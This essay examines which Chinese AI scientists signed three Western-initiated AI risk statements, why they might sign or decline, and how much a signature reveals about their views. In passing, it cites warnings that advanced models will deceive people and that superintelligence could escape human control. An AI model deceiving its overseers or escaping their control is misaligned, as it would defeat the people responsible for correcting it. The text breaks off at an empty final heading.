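# Should Chinese AI scientists sign AI risk statements started in the West?

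## The statements and the Chinese scientists who signed them

Since 2023, American organisations have published several short public warnings about advanced AI and invited scientists everywhere to sign them. Most of the prominent signers work in North America or Europe, but a few work in China, including some of the country's best-known computer scientists. A Western-initiated statement is a public text on AI risk that an organisation in the West drafts and launches before asking others to sign. Chinese scientists can sign such statements, avoid texts written in the West, or sign only texts that Chinese scientists helped to write. Few people have directly argued for one of these choices; mostly they have shown their answer by what they sign or draft.

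The question matters because a common objection to slowing AI down is that China would not join in, so a halt in the West would only hand China the lead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that launched two of the three statements discussed here, faced a version of this objection within days of its first letter. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Signatures from senior Chinese scientists offer a different reply. They suggest that some of the people in China who would have to slow down are worried too, though the signatories cannot commit Chinese companies or the government in Beijing to anything.

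Four scholars matter most here. Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile published by the Singapore Conference on AI, also lists a seat on China's national committee for AI governance and work for the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Yao heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

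Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search and AI company Baidu, is a chair professor at Tsinghua University and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua University AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, 2026). Xue Lan, whose background is in public policy rather than computer science, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (Tsinghua University I-AIIG, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng, Yao and Xue also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

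### The Pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute dates its first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to 22 March 2023. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by CLAI and CAIEG, two research centres that Zeng works with, puts the public launch a week later, on 29 March. The letter's signers asked every AI lab to stop training any system stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, at once and for six months or more. Other AI work could continue.

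The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter's recommendations for policymakers include new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. One of the dangers it describes is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

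Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The Institute acknowledged that the other signers learned of the letter only when asked to sign it. The Institute offers translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not Chinese.

The embargoed letter leaked on social media, and pranksters or malicious users added the names of people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute then tightened its procedure and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Its general rules for open letters require every published signature to pass an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature publicly. The letter's page shows a count of 31,810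 signatures.

Zeng's is one of them, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Other Chinese signers were less prominent. Communications Today, in *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, a syndicated news story, identified five in mainland China and Hong Kong:

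- Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's AI research institute
- Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology
- Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong
- Zhao Yaxiong, chief executive of the software start-up Tricorder Observability
- Chen Yongli, founder of the start-up Edgenesis

### The Extinction statement, May 2023

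On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a far shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It has no addressee and proposes no measure. On the statement's web page, the organisers explain that they kept it brief because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. A brief text would let them do so and let everyone see how many others agreed.

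The Center for AI Safety checked signatures by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release lists "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signers, which suggests that the organisers valued having them. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named three at launch: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua.

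The Center's own list confirms all three. Zhang is ninth, between Bill Gates and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Cai Hengjin, the Wuhan professor who had already signed the Pause letter, appear further down. The list also includes Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and two company researchers, Qin Hongwei of the computer-vision firm SenseTime and Zhang Hongyi of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

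Yao and Xue do not appear among the several hundred names that the Center displays. The press release listed three Turing Award winners among the signers at launch: Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman. Yao has also won the award, so the organisers would be unlikely to have left him out if he had signed by then.

### The Superintelligence Statement, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The launch release uses a slightly looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all". Neither document names a government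 or company that should impose the ban.

More than 800 people had signed when the press first reported the statement, and the Institute's list of its open letters now shows 134,015 signatures. The Institute's general checks, described above, apply here, but the total is little evidence that any particular scientist signed. For Chinese signers, the useful evidence is that the organiser or the press named them.

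The Future of Life Institute, in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, highlighted Yao alongside scientists such as Bengio, Russell and Hinton. Asia Business Daily, in *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, reported that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had both signed, and presented their signatures as notable at a time of growing competition between the United States and China.

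It is less clear whether Zeng and Xue signed. Neither the Institute's launch announcements nor the press report names them. Zeng has spoken in favour of the statement, or close to it. In an interview in China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argued for slowing down to lay a foundation for safety. The editors' introduction mentioned the open letter and the scientists who backed it, but did not count Zeng among them. The MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, lists Zeng as a signer of the two 2023 texts and does not mention the third. None of this rules out a signature, since press releases name only a handful of the people on a list this long, but present evidence does not support citing Zeng or Xue as a signer.

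### Who signed what

The table shows the signing records of the four central figures and of two others with a confirmed signature. "Unconfirmed" means that no organiser or news report cited above lists the person as a signatory, but nothing rules it out.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Unconfirmed | Signed | Signed |
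| Andrew Yao | Unconfirmed | Not on the displayed list | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Unconfirmed | Not on the displayed list | Unconfirmed |
| Cai Hengjin | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Unconfirmed | Signed | Unconfirmed |

No Chinese scientist is known to have signed all three statements, so the Chinese signers should not be described as a fixed group that signs whenever an American organisation asks. Xue has no confirmed signature on any of them but plainly cares about the subject. In April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, Xue joined Zeng and two Western scholars at a public meeting on Capitol Hill to warn of existential risks from AI.

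Almost none of the people who run China's leading AI companies have signed. The contrast with Western companies is sharpest on the Extinction statement, which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. The list that the Center for AI Safety displays includes no Chinese counterpart. The closest is Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed as China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics maker. Qin and Zhang Hongyi work for large Chinese technology companies but did not lead them.

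The head of one leading Chinese AI developer may have signed the Superintelligence Statement. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute mentioned a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who had signed, without giving an employer. Zhang Peng is the chief executive of Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models. If he is the same person, he has endorsed a conditional ban on the superintelligence that the whole industry is trying to build, which would be bigger news than any professor's signature. But the name is common, and the only evidence is that it matches. Industry support was thinner in 2025 than in 2023 on the Western side too. The newsletter mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none of those companies' chief executives.

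### A concern, a halt and a ban

The texts' demands are an obvious explanation for that decline. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* compared all three. By its account, the May 2023 sentence was meant to establish a consensus about risk, the Pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the 2025 statement combined a broad consensus with a call for action.

Signing the Extinction statement therefore commits a person to the least. Someone can agree that the risk deserves priority and still build the systems that pose it, as the laboratory heads who signed were doing. A Chinese professor who wants more safety research but no slowdown could sign it too.

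The Pause letter is the most concrete of the three. It called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so anyone could have checked afterwards whether the labs had complied. The Future of Life Institute stressed that the call concerned only the very small pool of developers able to train such models. In March 2023 that pool was in practice Western, so a scientist in Wuhan or Beijing who signed was mostly asking foreign companies to pause.

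By October 2025 this was no longer true. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had shown at the beginning of that year that it could compete with the leading American models, and a prohibition on superintelligence would bind Chinese developers along with everyone else. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin thus signed a statement that could restrain companies in their own country, with no set end date. Russell, who also signed, interpreted the proposal more mildly. In the launch release, now on the Institute's site as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), he described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The text allows that reading, since the prohibition would lapse once the conditions were met, but the proposal still goes much further than expressing a shared concern.

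The conditions are loose. According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected at the time that the statement gave no detail on how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can come first and prompt people to work out the details. The second condition, public support, is particularly awkward for a signer in China because the Institute did not specify, in the statement or the launch release, whose public has to agree or how anyone would measure support in China. The poll it released alongside the statement covered only Americans, 64% of whom thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

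## The case for signing, and how much a signature proves

### The signers' reasons

The Chinese signers of the Pause letter had different dangers in mind. In April 2023 the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted Cai Hengjin, the Wuhan professor, as saying that some people expected AI to take decades or centuries to outgrow human imagination, but "we only have a couple of years". Cai also thought it unwise to pray that a smarter AI would keep any compassion for humans. Another signer, identified only as Zhang and presumably Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing, wanted big companies' work on language models to be better coordinated. Zhang also worried about lost jobs and did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan talked mostly about teaching. The University of Hong Kong was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it decided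 on a policy.

Of these three, only Cai described anything like a loss of control. Signing the Pause letter shows that a person wanted more care with large language models, but not necessarily that they feared for human survival.

Yi Zeng plainly takes AI risk seriously. In July 2023 he briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI and published the text as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). He told the Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the short term, he said, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, nobody has given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. He suggested that the Council set up a working group, since experts could reach a consensus more easily.

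Zeng made his fullest case for slowing down in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The Chinese version, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), appeared on 9 January 2026, and China Daily ran English excerpts a month later. Zeng thinks developers can handle familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by attacking their own models, repairing them and testing again, but he does not expect this to be enough for superintelligence. Developers currently give AI human values by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He thinks this would probably stop working, and that a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. He argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone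 would take international cooperation, so countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

In April 2026 Zeng connected this view to the Superintelligence Statement while speaking by video at the Capitol Hill meeting that Xue also joined. The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In it, Zeng mentioned the statement as something "raised by" Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and himself "all together", and recalled writing online that the world was not ready for superintelligence. This is the best evidence so far that Zeng signed, and it may mean that Xue did too. But the spoken English is ambiguous, and a list of signatories would be better proof.

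Zeng also told the Washington audience that a mathematically guaranteed safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of proof. That work only loosely supports his claim, because it rules out a general method for checking every possible program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. His claim also creates a problem for the statement's requirement of scientific consensus on safety, since the ban would never end if scientists insisted on a perfect guarantee. Zeng seems to want something weaker, because he added that researchers can still "maximize the level of safety" before going further.

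### The argument from common knowledge

Signatures may also change what people in one country believe about the other. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Center for AI Safety gave creating common knowledge as one purpose of the Extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute gave it as the aim of the Superintelligence Statement. Applied to the United States and China, the argument goes like this:

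1. Leaders in both countries come to think that nobody could control a superintelligence, so building it first would be a disaster for the builder too.
2. Each side would then prefer that both hold back. But neither wants to hold back alone, since it would lose ground and still face whatever the other side built.
3. Each side's restraint therefore depends on whether it thinks the other also sees the danger.
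4. Private worry in Beijing cannot reassure anyone in Washington. A public list of names can, because Americans can read it and the Chinese signers know that they can.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would keep racing even if it were certain the other had stopped. If the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the other side is worried will not stop anyone. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first step, and scientists' signatures support that step only indirectly, because scientists do not decide what their governments do.

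The third step describes a real obstacle. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, cites a 2025 congressional hearing at which the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risk in China. He worried that Americans would agonise over the dangers and move too slowly. Zeng, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed public warnings, which is direct evidence against Mahnken's suspicion. Adding to that evidence is the strongest practical reason for a Chinese scientist to sign.

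MIRI uses Zeng's signatures in this way. Its memo lists 13 signs that China is willing to coordinate on AI, and Zeng's two signatures from 2023 share one entry. Most of the other entries concern the government, including President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". Because MIRI was looking for encouraging signs, the memo cannot show how typical they are. It also quotes Yao's 2025 warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, but omits his signature on the Superintelligence Statement, which might have helped MIRI's case more than Zeng's signatures on the earlier texts.

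### The argument on Capitol Hill

Senator Bernie Sanders put the argument to an American audience at the event where Zeng spoke. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) places the event in Washington on the evening of 29 April, which was 7 a.m. on 30 April for Zeng and Xue in China. Sanders sat beside Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, whom he introduced as the initiator of the Extinction statement. Sanders quoted both 2023 texts and Yao's warning about deception.

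Krueger said that "what about China?" was now the most common reply when he urged people to slow down. Tegmark answered the question with a comparison to the Cold War. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but the Soviet leadership knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide, and "We knew that they knew". Tegmark expects the same logic to work for superintelligence once security officials in both countries accept that the winner of the race would be the first to lose control. One weakness of the comparison is that both sides in the Cold War could be certain what a nuclear weapon would do, whereas many people who build AI still expect to control it.

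Xue called the idea of a race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones", areas of work in which both have an interest. He suggested that the two countries' scientists develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG included shared risk monitoring in its own account of the proposal.

The evening probably changed few minds. The audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals" to tell Americans how to regulate AI, and a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Sanders replied, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if President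 Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same.

In September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, becoming the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders was already worried before he invited anyone from China, so the bill is weak evidence that the Chinese scientists persuaded him. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "some joint guardrails" for AI, but there is little reason to credit the scientists' signatures for that.

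### Reasons to doubt a signature

Almost all the Chinese signers are academics, who can endorse a halt without giving up a product. Zeng considers this independence an advantage, and told Sanders's audience that scientists should speak for the truth and not "from the perspective of benefit". Independence makes a warning more believable but not more effective. Executives' signatures would not guarantee that a warning works either, since the American laboratory heads who signed the Extinction statement kept building AI.

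Critics of the Sanders event focused on the speakers' ties to the state. Fox News pointed out that Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, that Zeng is connected with the same committee, and that Tsinghua University receives state money. All this is true, but it is weak evidence of what Xue or Zeng believes. China's leading universities and research institutes are state institutions, so Chinese scientists would usually work for the state whether or not they were worried about AI.

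The political limits on what they can say matter more. As Logogram acknowledges, prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But they have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not settled its view, and Zeng seems to have used that room in his 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council. The verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that he introduced the briefing as his "personal view" and said that AI could cause human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately, thanked him, and called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it.

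Some also suspect that such warnings help Beijing whether or not the speaker means them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe the Sanders panel as part of a diplomatic campaign that presents China as a responsible leader on AI and spreads Chinese standards abroad. They think China's reputation benefits even when its engagement is more show than substance. Some of Zeng's language fits their description. In the People's Daily interview, he praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative and called for promoting it worldwide. But most of Wong and Fedasiuk's evidence concerns diplomats, regulators and technical standards. A scientist who wanted only to serve that campaign could have supported the official initiatives without signing an American non-profit's call for a prohibition.

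Prestige is a less sinister motive and perhaps a more common one. Logogram finds it plausible that some Chinese experts, especially those whose interest in AI safety is recent and shallow, speak about it largely to join a global class of farsighted technical visionaries. An American statement with Nobel laureates at the top of its list of signatories offers them that company. Prestige could also motivate a signer in California.

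### What each text would have cost China

A signature is better evidence that the signer is worried when the statement calls for measures that would burden the signer's own country. The Extinction statement calls for no specific measures, so it would have placed no burden on China.

The Pause letter may even have favoured China. Within two weeks of its publication, *Halting AI* (Das, 2023), an article on the Indian news site Firstpost, accused China of an ulterior motive. Das argued that Chinese companies would struggle to build anything better than GPT-4 because American export controls had cut them off from the best chips. A ceiling at that level would therefore hold back OpenAI while others caught up. Das had no evidence that any signer reasoned this way, and the reasons signers gave the South China Morning Post do not suggest it. But the incentive existed, and it makes the signatures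 less informative even if every signer was sincere.

The ban called for in the Superintelligence Statement would have bound both countries, and by late 2026 Chinese companies had more to lose from it. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist talks openly about AI that improves itself. His impression, though, is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If he is right, they would see a ban as a distant problem and would put up less resistance to a professor who supports one.

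Two other considerations reduce the downside of signing. A ban on both countries would stop the leader first, and Wong and Fedasiuk describe the United States as still ahead in the most advanced systems. A scientist who wanted China to gain time could therefore support a ban, although Chinese readers who suspect containment would expect the opposite result. The ban also looked remote when the statement came out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, judged that any reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. That already looks doubtful, because Axios reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's president said the company's new Astra model might count as artificial general intelligence. Even with these considerations, an unworried Chinese scientist had less reason to sign this statement than either of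 the other two texts.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much this difference matters. In an invented example, 100 of 200 Chinese AI scientists are truly worried about advanced AI. Before seeing any signatures, we would put the chance that a given scientist is worried at 50%.

Suppose first that a statement would require China to give something up. Thirty of 100 worried scientists sign it, as do 10 of 100 unworried ones, perhaps for prestige. Since 30 of the 40 signers are worried, a signature raises the chance that a scientist is worried from 50% to 75%.

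Now suppose that the text doesn't disadvantage China or even helps it. 30% of the worried scientists still sign, but now 25% of the unworried do too. The list grows to 55 names, 30 of them worried scientists, so a signature raises the chance that a scientist is worried only to about 55%.

| | Worried signers | Unworried signers | Chance that a signer is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text costs China something | 30 | 10 | 75% |
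| Text costs China little or helps it | 30 | 25 | About 55% |

The strength of a signature as evidence depends on the ratio between the two signing rates, which is 3 to 1 in the first case and 1.2 to 1 in the second. A longer list can thus be weaker evidence about each person on it. A missing name is weak evidence in either case. Even in the first, 70 of the 160 scientists who did not sign are worried, so a missing name lowers the chance that a scientist is worried only from 50% to about 44%. Xue's absence from the displayed Extinction list is therefore a poor reason to think he is unconcerned.

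A second signature usually adds less evidence than the first. Someone who signed one American statement for prestige would probably sign the next for the same reason, so the two signatures are not independent evidence.

### Longer records

Better evidence comes from what scientists say over many years and to audiences at home. Most of the statements that Logogram examined are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This would be a very ineffective way to mislead foreigners. Mainly, Chinese readers have learned from these statements that some of their country's most respected AI scientists see serious dangers.

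Zeng's record is long and consistent. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always been present, nearly repeating a sentence he had used at the Security Council three years earlier. The Chinese news site Guancha made it the headline of its report, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Between the two speeches he gave the People's Daily interview and spoke at the Sanders event, where he openly disagreed with Krueger. Zeng hopes that people will learn to treat other species better and so teach a future AI to be "super altruistic". He drew on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming to explain why, an argument unlikely to come from a diplomatic script.

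Zeng's earlier warnings are better evidence of what he believes than his later ones, because official opinion has since moved closer to his. By September 2026 Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same dangers, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could threaten human survival, although jacquesthibs points out that it did not call for slowing down. A Chinese scientist who voices the same fear now takes less political risk than Zeng did in 2023, so the warning is weaker evidence of what that scientist believes.

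A signer's longer record can also correct what a signature seems to show. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, signed the Pause letter too. He had written about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015 and co-written a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021. Yet in mid-2025 he told an interviewer that the right response was to speed up defences rather than slow AI down. He said people should build stronger shields, not blunt a spear for being too sharp. He did not withdraw his support for the 2023 pause, but it would be wrong to cite his signature as support for a halt today. Logogram found that his laboratory has not been a major producer of safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory under Zhou Bowen, by contrast, has made a greater commitment than signing a letter by supporting one of the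 largest groups of AI safety researchers in China.

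## The case against signing Western texts, and how China has received them

### Why a signature could backfire

A Chinese scientist could share the fears behind these statements and still have good reasons not to sign them. No prominent Chinese scientist is known to have made the full case against signing Western texts, but it is easy to reconstruct.

The case against signing starts with US restrictions on China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. On this view, Western calls to slow AI are part of the same effort to hold back China's technology. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quote Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute on how this looks from Beijing. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while limiting its computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation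 look like?"

None of the three statements mentions restricting China, but a suspicious reader could find support for the containment reading in the Pause letter. It recommended that governments track large pools of computing power, which could look like an extension of the chip controls. Readers in Beijing could also take the Future of Life Institute's reassurance that nobody could catch up in six months as a promise that America would still be ahead after the pause.

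A signer also risks seeming to serve a foreign agenda, partly because signers cannot choose who else signs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the Extinction statement alongside Yi Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, asked Washington in September 2026 to keep powerful chips out of China. A critic could now say that two senior Chinese scientists had supported Amodei's cause, even though the statement had not changed. Signers can attract suspicion abroad too, as when Das accused China of backing the Pause letter to catch up.

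Signing could also harm people who never signed. In 2023 China had few AI safety researchers, and much of the discussion there repeated Western ideas. Some sympathisers thought the subject would do better if it broke with the American subcultures that had promoted it, especially effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. They found that Chinese engineers would readily discuss AI risk but thought the movement strange. Others feared that if Western donors visibly gave large sums to Chinese safety groups, the Chinese government would suspect a foreign influence operation and crack down on the whole subject. A famous American letter with Chinese signatories carries a milder form of that risk.

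This last argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because an unpopular foreign letter can more easily discredit an obscure subject than a subject regulators already take seriously. The Carnegie Endowment reported in August 2024 that China's AI community had significantly changed how it viewed and discussed safety over the previous two years. By September 2026, the internet regulator's governance framework recognised loss of control as a risk, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

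### Critics and costs so far

No named Chinese critic is known to have called the 2023 or 2025 statements an attempt at containment, but other criticisms are on record. In April 2023 the South China Morning Post mentioned unnamed practitioners who accused the Pause letter of sowing fear. The state broadcaster's *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023) relayed a Reuters story about four experts who were unhappy with the letter, which had cited their work.

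Other Chinese experts think the danger is smaller or further away. In May 2023 the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao interviewed Zeng about why he had signed, and ran the interview alongside a long article quoting Liang Zheng, a vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Liang was fairly optimistic, though he admitted that AI was moving unusually fast. He pointed out that carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. He also compared intelligence to a ball and said that large language models had reached only its surface.

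Doubts like this are common among senior Chinese scientists. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who think it unwise to rely on large models alone to reach human-level AI. A scientist who expects these models to stall has little reason to sign a call to pause them, whoever wrote it. But a scientist can doubt the models and still support a pause, as Zeng did. He told Wenhui Bao that current systems only seem intelligent and have no real understanding, yet he wanted a pause because companies were rushing to build large models and few said how they would prevent the risks. He thought six months would help but not be enough.

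There is also no report that anyone suffered for signing. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. The following June, their university publicised their signatures on another warning in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which listed the senior posts both still held. Tsinghua is unlikely to have done this if it found their signatures embarrassing.

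This evidence has limits. A quiet warning from a superior or a rejected grant application would probably never reach a newspaper. Yao and Zhang are also unusually eminent, so a junior researcher could not count on the same treatment. And if the risk of trouble kept some scientists from signing, the lists of signatories would not show it.

### What Chinese respondents thought of a pause

Zeng's two centres, CLAI and CAIEG, ran the only known survey of Chinese opinion on the Pause letter itself. Their anonymous online questionnaire had 566 responses from across China by 4 April 2023, six days after the letter's launch.

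| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.4% |
| Pause research on all large models for six months | 5.7% |
| Do not pause | 30.6% |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.5% |

The published figures don't account for about 7% of respondents. The two groups in favour of a pause together make up 33.0%, slightly more than the 30.6% against, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. Its margin of error would be nearly seven percentage points even in a perfectly random sample of 566 people.

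The sample was self-selected, and 92% of respondents already knew about large AI models, so they were far better informed than the Chinese public. Zeng, who had just signed the letter, was first author on the analysis. If his involvement influenced who took part, it probably raised support for the pause.

Respondents agreed much more about regulation, with 90.8% wanting a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services. Even among opponents of the pause, 83% wanted one. Among people who worked on large models, about 46% opposed a pause and 81% supported mandatory rules. Most respondents evidently did not think that worrying about AI naturally leads to a halt, and 86% thought continued work on large models would be good for society.

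Some opponents thought that the benefits outweighed the harms, or that China could develop and regulate AI at the same time. Others thought that nobody would really stop, that the call was "just a show", or that the models were overrated. The published summary does not include the objection that the letter was American or aimed at China, and this absence bears directly on the containment reading. Fear of censorship would not explain it, since people in China can safely express suspicion of Washington. But Zeng's team chose what to summarise and may have left out a few such answers.

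A separate survey, the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, found less desire for a pause among Chinese students than in two American polls from 2023, in which 51% and about 60% of respondents supported one. Students at top universities are not typical of China, but the country's AI companies recruit from them.

### The press, in English and in Chinese

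Parts of the state press were surprisingly warm towards the Pause letter. The China Daily editorial *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) said on 3 April, "It is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems." Ten days later, Gong's opinion piece in Science and Technology Daily, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (2023), called the letter imperfect but correct in spirit. Neither piece treated the letter as an American scheme.

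Both pieces were in English, though, so they are better evidence of the image state newspapers wanted to present abroad than of what Chinese readers were hearing. Wenhui Bao's interview with Zeng is better evidence of what those readers heard, because it was in Chinese and in a newspaper for a local audience. Sympathy in the press also did not mean that companies agreed. China Daily reported in the caption on its own editorial that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or slowdown.

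A later study, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), covers Chinese-language media more systematically. A researcher on a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. The essays included *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. Of the sources, 85% were neutral, meaning they took no position on what they described. One widely read account on the messaging app WeChat called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is among the best-known supporters of chip controls on China.

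The same study gives a reason not to make too much of this. Only 43% of the sources mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and for Amodei's essay the share was 18%. A leading financial news site published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment company's version replaced the Party with "large state entities". The researcher thinks editors mostly made these cuts on their own initiative, partly from caution and partly because readers cared more about the technology.

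Many Chinese readers therefore saw Amodei's warnings without his hostility to their government. Their calm reaction is good evidence that they will listen to an American who warns about AI, but poor evidence of how they would react to a text that openly treats China as the opponent. Also, the study covered essays, which nobody had to sign. A newspaper can summarise an essay without endorsing it, but a scientist who signs a statement endorses it.

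### September 2026

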